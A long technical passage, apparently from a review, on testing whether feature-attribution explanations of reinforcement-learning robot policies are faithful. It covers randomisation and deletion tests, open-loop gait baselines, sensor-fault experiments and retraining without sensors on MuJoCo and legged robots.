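The method ranked pole angle first in pole balancing and horizontal position first in Lunar Lander. Da Costa Cunha and colleagues take this match with physics as evidence that the method identifies which features matter for the agent's decisions. But the formula does not include the policy, so with the states and actions held fixed, scrambling every weight in the policy would leave the scores unchanged. The ranking is plausible and may be a good account of how a pole falls, but it does not explain how the agent acts.

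They also report that the scores vary 82 per cent less between nearby states than random scores do. This does not show that the scores are faithful to the policy, because a method that returned the same numbers for every policy would be even more stable.

Later work has made the results of randomisation tests harder to interpret. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that the results depend on how one randomises the weights. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) argues that a method can fail for reasons other than ignoring the weights, and notes that the original tests compared maps without the signs of their values.

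HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, can produce such a false alarm. If the software does not normalise the observations, a network with random weights will respond mostly to the angular velocities because they are larger numbers than the angles. A trained network may also respond mostly to velocities, for good reasons. The two rankings would then look alike even though the method had explained both networks correctly. Comparing signed credits for each torque, rather than one overall ranking, makes this less likely.

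Passing the test does little to show that an explanation is faithful. A program that computed the Jacobian correctly but mislabeled its columns would still pass, because its chart would change completely after scrambling.

Researchers were late to apply these checks to game-playing agents. In 2019, Atrey and colleagues reviewed the use of Atari saliency maps and complained that researchers were drawing unfalsifiable conclusions from them. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021) presented what it calls the first computational comparison of how faithful such maps are for reinforcement-learning agents. It used the randomisation check and an insertion test, which measures whether the pixels that a map ranks highest influence the agent's decision.

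### Deleting the top-ranked features

The third test checks a feature ranking by replacing feature values. If the three top-ranked features drive the back thigh's torque, replacing their values should change that torque more than replacing the values of three other features would. The analyst generates the new values with one of the perturbation procedures described earlier and must report which one.

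The comparison groups, usually the bottom-ranked features and a random selection, matter as much as the deletion. HalfCheetah's features form only 680 groups of three, so a program can delete every group in turn instead of sampling, and report where the top-ranked group places. If deleting that group has a larger effect than deleting 670 of the others, the result is good evidence for the ranking, but a result that exceeds only 400 is not much better than chance.

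*GNN-VIEW* (2026), a tool for explaining neural networks that model the Earth system, adds a control that suits robots well: it also deletes the inputs in order of their size alone. Deleting a feature with a wide range may change the output most because deletion moves that feature furthest, so a method that only picks out large inputs could look faithful. The equivalent for HalfCheetah is to rank the features by their standard deviation. *GNN-VIEW* also removes each of 166 input fields on its own and correlates the change in the prediction with the field's credit. In its main example, a forecast of Hurricane Laura, integrated gradients did well at identifying the inputs behind the prediction.

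*Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that researchers sometimes measure faithfulness by whether the credits add up to the change in output. This popular check cannot test integrated gradients or Shapley values, because their credits are guaranteed to add up for any policy, however badly they describe it.

Deletion over a whole episode measures something different. *IMPACT-VLA* (2026) studies vision-language-action policies, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. It divides the policy's input into blocks, ranks them, and reruns the robot from the same starting point with the top-ranked blocks replaced. It also runs the reverse test, in which the policy keeps only those blocks. In the table, higher is better in both columns, and each figure summarises results from tests with different numbers of blocks.

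| How the blocks were ranked | Success lost when the top blocks go | Success recovered when only they remain |
|---|---|---|
| *IMPACT-VLA*, by effect on whole episodes | 0.810 | 0.104 |
| Leaving out one block at a time | 0.780 | 0.017 |
| By change in the immediate action | 0.670 | 0.030 |

The ranking by immediate action was clearly worse than *IMPACT-VLA*'s on both measures. This fits the adversarial-noise results on MuJoCo bodies, where the size of a change in action poorly predicted the damage. But the comparison is a little unfair, because the test scores effects on whole episodes and only some of the rankings are designed to measure those. A ranking by immediate action could be faithful to the action and still score worse. The one-step test is better suited to explaining torques, and the whole-episode test to explaining the return.

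Whole-episode deletion also saturates quickly. If HalfCheetah falls over when it loses any one of ten features, all ten look equally important. Replacing the values for a short stretch, or on only some steps, makes the features easier to tell apart.

### When the altered input lies outside training

Deletion has a trap, and it is the validity condition again: an altered state may be unlike anything in training. Take the policy from the discussion of Shapley values,

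a = 0.2·s₁ + 0.4·max(0, s₁ − s₂)

where the two features are always equal, at either 1 or −1. While the body runs, the torque is only ever 0.2 or −0.2. Now delete s₂ in the state (1, 1) by replacing it with −1. The torque jumps from 0.2 to 1.0, a change twice as large as the policy's entire normal range. The deletion test reports a very important feature, on the strength of a term that is never active in the gait.

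The problem grows as more features are replaced. After one replacement, 16 of HalfCheetah's 17 features still come from the same real moment in the stride, but after ten, only seven do. *MCIR* (2026), which introduces an attribution method for correlated features, therefore interprets the later part of its deletion curves separately from the start.

A deletion test can be partly circular when it evaluates Shapley values computed with independent replacement. Those values come from running the network on mixed states. If the test also mixes states independently, a good score partly reflects the assumption they share. Repeating the test with replacements drawn from similar states is a useful check.

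The analyst can at least measure how far each altered state is from those in the replay buffer. After dividing each feature by its standard deviation, a program finds the nearest state in the buffer and compares its distance with the typical distance between states from different episodes. If altering the top-ranked features has a larger effect than altering random ones only among the distant states, the test has measured how the network behaves outside its normal gait. A simpler warning sign is a change in torque larger than any the policy makes while running.

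Training the policy on incomplete observations is the thorough way to make deletion tests valid, but it changes the policy. *Observation Space Matters* (2020) trains with dropout, which blanks observation channels at random, so that its test can measure each channel's importance. On the MuJoCo task Hopper, the average score was 3,385 without dropout, 2,685 with a dropout rate of 1 per cent, and 1,051 with the 10 per cent that the study chose. Its deletions are more valid than most, but they test a policy with less than a third of the original's return.

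### Forecasting the action

A ranking makes only a vague prediction: that some changes will matter more than others. The fourth test demands a number. The analyst chooses a set of changes in advance, uses the explanation to forecast each change in torque, and only then runs the network. A natural score is

1 − Σ(Δ − Δ̂)² / ΣΔ²

which is 1 for perfect forecasts and 0 for an explanation that does no better than "nothing will happen". Shuffling the feature labels and forecasting again gives a second baseline.

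The test quickly shows the limits of each kind of explanation. In the earlier example of the saturated torque a = tanh(5s) at s = 1, the derivative is 0.0009 and the credit from a baseline of 0 is 0.9999. Moving s halfway back to 0 lowers the torque by only about 0.013, although a reader might reasonably assume it would remove half of that credit.

| Change in s | Real change in torque | Forecast from the derivative | Forecast from the credit |
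|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 0.9 | −0.0002 | −0.0001 | −0.1 |
| 1 to 0.5 | −0.013 | −0.0005 | −0.5 |
| 1 to 0 | −1.0 | −0.0009 | −1.0 |

The derivative is nearly right for the smallest change but useless for the largest, and the credit is right only for a full return to the baseline. Neither is very accurate for intermediate changes, which may include many of those in a real stride.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, proved that the weakness of credits in this role extends to every method with both the completeness and linearity properties described earlier. If the models are moderately rich, as neural networks easily are, such a method can fail to beat random guessing about how the model behaves. The 2022 preprint names integrated gradients and SHAP as examples of these methods.

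Even with only one feature, its credit does not determine how the torque responds to a small change in that feature. Suppose two policies both output a torque of 0 at the baseline, s = 0, and 0.8 in the current state, s = 1. Completeness forces a credit of 0.8 for both. The first policy is the straight line a = 0.8s. The second rises to 1.0 at s = 0.9 and then falls with a slope of −2. Raising s by 0.05 increases the first policy's torque by 0.04 but decreases the second's by 0.1. For integrated gradients and SHAP with independent replacement, the example extends to 17 features when the torque is a sum of separate curves, one per feature, because each feature's credit then depends only on its own curve.

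The theorems show that SHAP can mislead, but not that it does so on every policy. They don't cover linear models, where the credit and the distance from the baseline together give the slope, or infinitesimal changes, which the derivative describes exactly. They also apply only to inferences from the credits alone. Someone who wants to know how the back thigh's torque responds to the front foot's angle can run the network on a hundred different angles. For a question that specific, repeated querying usually makes the attribution unnecessary.

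Surrogates are the most natural candidates for the forecasting test because they output a torque for any state. However, a second neural network trained to copy the policy might score 0.99 without explaining anything, since the score measures agreement with the policy and not readability.

### Stability, and why agreement is not proof

The last test repeats the explanation after changing something that shouldn't matter, or something whose effect is worth knowing. Running the same calculation twice on the same network should give the same answer, and if it doesn't, the method needs more samples. Changing the baseline can change the answer because it changes the question, so a conclusion that holds for only one baseline should be stated with that baseline.

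Retraining the policy from a new random seed is the hardest case to interpret, because the new network may really work differently. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proved that some instability in feature rankings is unavoidable when features rise and fall together. Suppose training can produce two equally good models, one of which relies more on s₁ and the other more on s₂. A faithful ranking must put s₁ first for one model and s₂ first for the other, so it cannot also be stable, which would require the same order for both. A ranking can avoid this conflict only by leaving the two features unordered.

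When two features have interchangeable roles, retraining reverses their ranking half the time. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68 per cent of the 77 public datasets they surveyed. The survey concerns ordinary prediction rather than control, and much of their theory is specific to tree models. But the core argument depends only on correlated features and several equally good solutions, and both conditions are likely to hold for a HalfCheetah gait.

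They propose averaging the scores over at least 25 separately trained models and reporting a tie where the order is unclear. For a policy, this average describes what the training procedure tends to produce, which is useful to someone designing sensors. But it may be wrong about the particular network driving the robot, and an analyst who must explain that network should accept that retraining may change its ranking.

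Agreement between explanation methods is reassuring only if they could have disagreed. Methods do not provide independent evidence if they use the same derivatives or the same artificial states, as in Bezold and colleagues' compressor study.

Disagreement between explanations is equally hard to interpret. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) tested explanations of neural networks that plan delivery routes one stop at a time. Altering the stop with the most credit changed the network's decision in 47 to 52 per cent of steps. Three attribution methods scored within 0.02 of one another on this deletion test, averaged over six versions of the network, yet they highlighted different kinds of input, so the test gave no basis for choosing between them. The study also ran the test on networks with random weights. For one design, the trained networks changed their decisions only about 1.7 times as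 often as the random ones, so more than half of the apparent success in that case would have occurred without training.

### Evidence from inside the network

All five tests use only the policy's inputs and outputs, so they cannot determine whether its hidden units represent something such as the phase of the stride.

Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation*, looked for such units in HalfCheetah policies. They trained several kinds of small network with PPO, recorded individual neurons, and fitted a decision tree to predict each neuron's activity from the body's state. In one kind of network, neuron 7's activity rose and fell with the stride. Its tree used the back thigh's position and the front shin's velocity to separate time on the ground from time in the air. Neuron 3 was most active when the gait was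 at risk of failing, such as when a foot came down too early and the body tripped or flipped forwards.

Neuron 7 is weaker evidence than it looks, because all the joints swing in rhythm during a steady gait, so almost any unit that receives their angles will be rhythmic too, even one with random weights. The randomisation test applies here as well. It would involve fitting the same trees to a scrambled network, fed with the same recorded states, and checking whether its neurons look any less meaningful. Neuron 3 is more interesting because stumbles are rare and varied. However, a tree that predicts a neuron's activity shows what information the neuron carries, and the torques may depend little on that information.

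*Human-AI Shared Control via Policy Dissection* (2022) matches units to movements by frequency. For each aspect of the body's motion, it picks the unit whose activity has the most similar frequency spectrum over time. This should work best when different movements have different rhythms. HalfCheetah's joints mostly move at the same rhythm, so many units might match a movement equally well. To show that a unit controls a movement, a researcher has to alter the unit's activity and check whether the movement changes.

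*Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle, 2025) reports the effects of disabling groups of units, though not in MuJoCo. The agents moved around small grids towards a goal or a key. A penalty on long connections during training encouraged the network to separate into modules, and an algorithm then found them. Soligo and colleagues disabled one module at a time by setting all its parameters to −50, and counted the agent's moves over 10,000 episodes. In a three-dimensional grid, disabling one module cut forward and backward moves by 83 per cent, and disabling a module in another network cut up and down moves by 95 per cent.

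The separation was less clean in a network with a weaker penalty. There, disabling one module reduced up and down moves by 91 per cent, but disabling the other reduced left and right moves by only 42 per cent.

How one interferes with a module also matters. Reversing the signs of its parameters reduced the return much more than disabling it did, by an average of 73 per cent rather than 36 in the three-dimensional grid. The agent mostly stopped moving along one axis when the module was disabled, but moved the wrong way when the signs were reversed. If Soligo and colleagues had only reversed the signs and measured the return, they would have learned that the module was important but not what it did.

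This is much stronger evidence than a matching rhythm, but it is not post-hoc explanation, because the penalty changed the policy. By the time modules emerged, the penalty had reduced the return by between 0.8 and 12.5 per cent, depending on the task. Moves along different axes of a grid are also unusually easy to separate. HalfCheetah's six torques have to be coordinated within every stride, and nobody seems to have shown that a running policy divides into modules in this way.

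Research on the internals of robot policies has recently concentrated on the much larger vision-language-action models, and even there *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) calls it "significantly underexplored". That paper cites work in which adding a chosen pattern of activity to the network changed a robot's speed and height. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) silences internal features while the robot acts and compares the drop in success with the drop from silencing randomly chosen active features. This control is essential, since the paper attributes some of its own results to broad sensitivity to interference rather than to features tied to particular events.

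The same design would be easy to apply to HalfCheetah. An experimenter could start the body just before a stumble and hold neuron 3 at its average value from normal running, which keeps the hidden layer closer to its usual activations than setting the neuron to zero. The controls would be to hold other neurons in the same way, and to hold neuron 3 during normal strides. If the body fell more often only when neuron 3 was held during a stumble, that would be good evidence that the network uses neuron 3 to recover.

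## Testing whether the task needs a feature: sensor faults, retraining and control without sensors

An explanation describes only one network, so it can pass every test of faithfulness and still not show which sensors a robot needs. Another network could produce the same motion from a different sensor, as the earlier example of two equal features showed.

Whether a task needs a feature depends on how well the best possible policies perform with and without it. Let J be the highest return any policy can achieve with all the features, and J₋ⱼ the highest without feature j. The larger J − J₋ⱼ is, the more the task needs feature j. Nobody can calculate either number for HalfCheetah, and each trained policy gives only a lower bound because a better one may exist. One success without the feature is therefore stronger evidence than repeated failures.

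In practice, the test has four steps.

1. Corrupt the feature for whole episodes while the finished policy runs. The lost return measures how much this policy relies on it.
2. Train new policies without the feature, or with enough noise on it to make it useless.
3. Train the same number of policies with every feature intact, using the same algorithm and number of steps, and compare the average returns.
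4. If the policies without the feature do worse, try longer training, another algorithm or a network with memory before concluding that the task needs it.

For the first step, replacing a feature with values from other runs is more realistic than replacing it with zeros. *Multi-Domain Motion Embedding* (2025) describes a humanoid policy with two encoders, small networks that summarise the motion it has to imitate. At every control step, the experimenters shuffled one encoder's output among 1,000 robots running in parallel. The policy relied mainly on one encoder, although the other could support the same task when trained alone.

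### Moving without feedback

Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, went further and generated whole gaits without using the body's state. In their method, each joint follows its own oscillator:

qᵢ(t) = aᵢ · sin(θᵢ(t) + φᵢ) + bᵢ

Here qᵢ is the target angle of joint i, aᵢ and bᵢ are the size and centre of its swing, and φᵢ is its timing relative to the other joints. The clock θᵢ advances at speed ω_swing while the sine is positive and at ω_stance otherwise. All joints share these two speeds. HalfCheetah's gait depends on 19 numbers. Swimmer's depends on only three, because Raffin and colleagues fixed the size and centre of its swings.

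They tuned these numbers with CMA-ES, a search algorithm that tests a batch of candidate settings, then draws the next batch closer to those with the highest returns. They trained the learning algorithms for a million steps and repeated every experiment with 10 random seeds. The table gives average returns.

| Task | Oscillators | Oscillators, triple budget | PPO | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 356 | 357 | 334 | 240 |
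| HalfCheetah | 2,400 | 4,003 | 1,770 | 10,538 |
| Hopper | 1,241 | 2,056 | 1,817 | 4,039 |
| Walker2d | 1,508 | 2,500 | 1,817 | 3,192 |
| Ant | 1,235 | 2,130 | 796 | 4,514 |

The oscillators did about as well as PPO overall, and worse than SAC in every environment except Swimmer. PPO's results for Hopper and Walker2d are identical, including standard errors, so one of them is probably a copying mistake.

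On Swimmer, the oscillators' return was 356, close to the 365 that Mania and colleagues reported as their best with linear policies. Using a single speed for both halves of the cycle did not change the return, but making the two joints swing in unison lowered it to −82, so the body moved backwards. Swimming therefore requires the lag between the joints, but not sensor corrections to the rhythm. The HalfCheetah result is weaker evidence. It shows that a body can run at about 2.4 metres per second without feedback to its gait, or 4 with more tuning, but SAC's policies ran at more than 10.

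The term "open-loop" also needs a qualification. The oscillators produce target angles, and a simple controller turns these into torques:

torque = k_p · (target angle − actual angle) − k_d · angular velocity

This controller reads every joint's angle and velocity, which make up 4 of Swimmer's 8 features and 12 of HalfCheetah's 17. Raffin and colleagues count the controller as part of the environment because real robots usually come with one. But for a policy that outputs torques directly, the experiment shows only that the other features are unnecessary. In Swimmer, these are the front link's angle and angular velocity and the two velocities of its tip. In HalfCheetah, they are the torso's height, tilt and three velocities, and the conclusion holds only at the oscillators' lower speed.

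Raffin and colleagues suggest that more oscillators could replace the controller, because its torques look periodic, but they did not try this. In *A Pontryagin Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, Eberhard, Vernade and Muehlebach (2025) developed algorithms that learn a fixed sequence of actions, which uses no feedback, instead of a policy. They tested the algorithms on two MuJoCo tasks.

Whether a task needs sensor feedback also depends on what can go wrong. The oscillators earned lower returns when Raffin and colleagues pushed the bodies at random moments, and they cannot recover from a fall. *SENSE-STEP* (2026) found that a learned policy with feedback moved a soft four-legged robot further than open-loop control did, even on flat ground. Some trained networks combine open-loop control with feedback. *Reinforcement Learning on Cost-Constrained Quadrupedal Hardware* (2026) describes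 a policy with memory, trained on an ordinary walking reward, that generated a stepping rhythm without sensory confirmation and used motion-sensor readings only to adjust the rhythm for balance.

### Breaking one sensor

Raffin and colleagues then corrupted the first number in each observation while the trained policies ran. In their revised 2024 version, the faults are random noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 or 0.5, and a reading stuck at 0 or 5.

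SAC's score fell rapidly under noise and sensor faults. PPO and linear policies also lost return, but less. The oscillators were unaffected because they don't use the sensor. When Raffin and colleagues trained SAC with noise of 0.2 on the same sensor, it became much less vulnerable. They conclude that the noise-trained policies had learned to disregard the sensor and that it is not essential for good results, even though ordinary SAC had become highly sensitive to it.

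The main conclusion is convincing, but the same fault is more severe for some bodies than others. The first number in the observation is the torso's height in four of the tasks and the front link's angle in Swimmer. A reading of 0 is close to HalfCheetah's starting height, but it would put Hopper's torso, which starts at 1.25 metres, on the floor. A height of 5 metres is far too high for either.

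The training noise has the same problem. If a feature has standard deviation σ and its sensor adds noise of 0.2, the best linear estimate of its deviation from average gives the reading a weight of

σ² / (σ² + 0.2²)

The weight is 0.06 for a height that varies by 0.05 metres, so a good policy should nearly ignore the sensor. It is 0.86 for an angle that varies by 0.5 radians, so the sensor is still useful. Good returns after noisy training are therefore stronger evidence that a policy doesn't need torso height than that Swimmer doesn't need its front link's angle. For Swimmer, the oscillators are better evidence than noisy training.

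Sensitivity to unneeded inputs also causes trouble outside MuJoCo. *How to Better Train VLAs* (2026), which reports lessons from a robotics competition, describes two-armed robots doing tasks that needed only one arm. The idle arm had hardly moved in the training demonstrations. In simulation, nudging it slightly could destabilise the whole policy and sometimes made the robot collapse. Two teams found that removing the idle parts' inputs and outputs helped.

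### Torso height in HalfCheetah

These results are directly relevant to the HalfCheetah phase study, because torso height is that task's first observation. Yasui and colleagues list it among the main influences on the torques in six of their ten phases. They suggest that while the robot is in the air, the policy uses the robot's distance from the ground to time its landing and control its posture.

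Their policy may rely on height even if the HalfCheetah task does not require it. While a foot is on the ground, the leg's angles and the body's tilt determine the torso's height. They do not when the robot is in the air, but if its gait is regular, the other 16 features indicate the point in the stride and therefore the approximate height. A network can thus read the height directly or infer it. Ordinary training does little to favour either method, whereas adding noise to the height sensor during training favours inference.

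However, the two studies do not show that both statements are true of the same policy. Yasui and colleagues analysed one TD3 policy, while Raffin and colleagues broke the sensors of SAC policies and pooled the scores over five bodies, so the drop in HalfCheetah's own score is unclear. The importance of height in the phase study comes from additive models, which fit the torques imperfectly and can attribute to height the effect of a feature that varies with it. The oscillators, which certainly do not use height, run at a quarter of the TD3 policy's speed.

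For a direct test, an experimenter could replace the TD3 policy's height reading with readings from other runs for whole episodes, then train ten new TD3 policies on the remaining 16 features. If the original policy slowed badly and the new ones still returned about 9,700, both statements would hold for the same body and algorithm.

Ten seeds would be enough to detect a large loss but not a small one. In Raffin and colleagues' experiments, SAC's average on HalfCheetah has a standard error of 286. With that much variation, the averages of two groups of ten policies would have to differ by about 850, or 8 per cent, for the difference to be unlikely to be due to chance. On Swimmer, SAC's average is 240 with a standard error of 39, so even a 40 per cent loss could be due to chance.

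### Retraining without a sensor

Running this test on every HalfCheetah feature would take 170 training runs, or about 85 hours if each SAC run takes half an hour, as Raffin and colleagues report with a graphics processor. Stahlhofen, Hermes and colleagues (2026) describe a possible shortcut in *Admissable*. They trained a single SAC policy to cope with the loss of any one feature. In each training episode, they replaced one feature with zero and told the policy which one was missing. Every 5,000 steps, they measured the return with each feature missing in turn and began hiding the most damaging ones more often. With their settings, a feature whose loss leaves a return of 500 is hidden six times as often as one whose loss leaves 3,000.

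They compared this with hiding all features equally often, on Hopper, Walker2d and Ant, using five runs of each. They measured the return after removing the feature whose loss hurt the policy most. Focusing on the features whose loss was damaging gave higher returns on all three bodies, with the largest advantage on Ant. Ant policies trained with all features hidden equally often still failed catastrophically without one particular feature. This version of Ant has 105 features, so each was missing in fewer than 1 in 100 of those training episodes. An analyst who had tried only equal hiding might have concluded that Ant needs the feature, when the policy had had too little practice without it.

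Other features can also make up for a missing one. In *Blind Dexterity*, Bhatt, Kaidanov and colleagues (2026) trained a Unitree G1 humanoid robot to walk with and without its inertial sensor, which measures the body's orientation and rotation. The table shows averages over five seeds in simulation.

| Inputs besides joint angles and velocities | Episodes survived | Error in walking speed |
|---|---|---|
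| Inertial sensor and previous command | 96.1% | 0.34 m/s |
| Previous command only | 90.4% | 0.39 m/s |
| Neither | 89.1% | 0.44 m/s |

The difference between a joint's commanded and actual angle indicates the load on it, so a policy that receives both can partly infer how the body is leaning. Whether walking "needs" the inertial sensor depends on how well the robot must walk. Without the sensor, it usually stays up but follows the requested speed less accurately. In a separate test with a hard push, the policy with neither extra input fell short of recovering, while the other two policies recovered.

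Removing one group of sensors at a time can also fail to show that the task needs at least one of two groups. Wang and Chen (2025), in *Success in Humanoid Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observation*, removed groups of inputs from MuJoCo's Humanoid and gave the policy a short history of past observations. Over the last quarter of training, the average return was 3,658 without velocities and 5,017 without forces, but only 1,382 without both. Training for three times as long raised the return without velocities to 4,573 but did not help when forces were missing too. Velocities and forces seem to be partial substitutes, so the task doesn't need both groups but, at least with this method, does need one of them.

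Wang and Chen also report that policies without force inputs beat a standard TD3 policy with every input, which averaged 4,092. The difference may be due to history, which the TD3 policy lacked. Wang and Chen do not report their own method with all the inputs, so the comparison doesn't show that force readings are harmful.

Low returns after retraining are harder to interpret. In *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping*, Juliani, Li and Bareinboim (2026) trained SAC on Hopper without the angle of its thigh joint. It reached less than half the return of SAC with all the features, which they attribute to the agent not knowing how to move the joint. They also used recordings of other agents to learn an extra training reward that does not change which policy is best. Adding this reward consistently improved on ordinary training across a range of tasks with missing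 observations. Some of the loss in such tasks therefore comes from the difficulty of learning rather than a lack of information.

The clearest case comes from a physical experiment with flowing water. In *Privileged observations enable rapid and reliable policy discovery*, Terpin and D'Andrea (2025) trained agents to rotate a cylinder to raise or lower its drag. Some agents received a live map of the flow around the cylinder and others did not. Terpin and D'Andrea also replayed, as fixed sequences and without sensors, the actions of the agents that had the map. Each training condition had ten runs.

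| Goal | Trained with flow map | Trained without it | Replay without sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise drag | +25.5% | +1.8% | +23.2% |
| Lower drag | −32.4% | −31.4% | −32.1% |

The agent needed the flow map to discover which actions raise drag, but not to carry them out. All ten runs without the map failed, so retraining alone would suggest that the task requires it. But the replays show that a fixed sequence of actions can raise drag nearly as much with no sensors. Terpin and D'Andrea attribute the difference between lowering and raising drag to a dip in drag that usually occurs when the cylinder starts to move. This dip rewards an agent trying to lower drag and discourages one trying to raise it.

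With a simulated robot, an experimenter can easily add a replay test to the retraining test by recording a good policy's torques and playing them back from slightly different starting postures. A policy that depends on feedback should do better than the recording from those postures. Replaying the torques from the original starting state proves little, because MuJoCo is deterministic and an exact replay will always reproduce the run.

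### Choosing sensors from an explanation

If a feature ranking reflects what the task needs, it should help engineers choose sensors for new policies. Yu, Yang and colleagues tested this on the four-legged A1 robot in *Identifying Important Sensory Feedback for Learning Locomotion Skills* (2023). They trained policies with nine kinds of feedback, 64 numbers in all, and ranked the kinds using integrated gradients. Joint angles, the direction of gravity, and the body's linear and angular velocities ranked highest and together accounted for about 80 per cent of the total importance. They then trained new policies using only the most important kinds for each skill.

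| Skill | Feedback kept | Performance relative to all 64 numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Getting up after a fall | joint angles, gravity (15 numbers) | 94.7% |
| Trotting | the same, plus linear velocity (18) | 99.1% |
| Bounding | the same, plus angular velocity (21) | 93.7% |

The 21 numbers used for bounding were also enough to learn two gaits that were not used in the ranking, pacing at 0.46 metres per second and galloping at 1.57. This is good evidence that these gaits don't need the other 43 numbers, which include joint velocities, torques and foot contacts.

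The percentages overstate how well the policies with fewer inputs move the robot. Performance in trotting and bounding is an average of five measures, three of which are torque use, body height and body orientation. A robot that stood upright without moving could match the full policy on those three and score at least 60 per cent. The policies with fewer inputs also started their training episodes from hand-picked postures, while the full policies started from random ones, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the sensors.

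Trotting and bounding policies also received a clock signal that marks the point in the stride. Yu and colleagues left it out of the main ranking, but in a separate analysis it accounted for 28 per cent of the importance for trotting and 38 per cent for bounding, more than any kind of feedback. They report that the robot could not learn a cyclic gait without it. As with the oscillators, the basic rhythm did not have to come from sensors.

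Confirming the ranking itself would require knowing how well other selections of sensors do. Yu and colleagues did train policies on the five lowest-ranked kinds of feedback, but these reached only 11.7 per cent of the full policy's forward speed when trotting and 5.9 per cent when bounding. The low-ranked set was at least twice as large as the sets in the table, so its failure can't be due to having too few inputs. The failure shows that the top four kinds include something necessary for these gaits, or at least for training.

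However, they do not report results for random selections of the same size. Of the 126 ways to choose four kinds of feedback out of nine, many might work as well as the top four. In the deletion test from *IMPACT-VLA*, even a random ranking scored 0.278, about a third of the best ranking's score.

The scoring method also exaggerates the gap between high and low ranks. Yu and colleagues subtract the average credit from every credit and set negative results to zero. If five features had credits of 3, 2, 1, 1 and 1, the top two would have 62.5 per cent of the total before this step and 100 per cent after it.

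An especially informative test would be to train policies on foot positions instead of joint angles. The positions of the feet relative to the body rank low, but together with the direction of gravity they largely determine the joint angles, which rank high. If these policies trotted equally well, foot positions and joint angles would be interchangeable sources of information despite their different ranks, and an engineer could use whichever was cheaper to measure.
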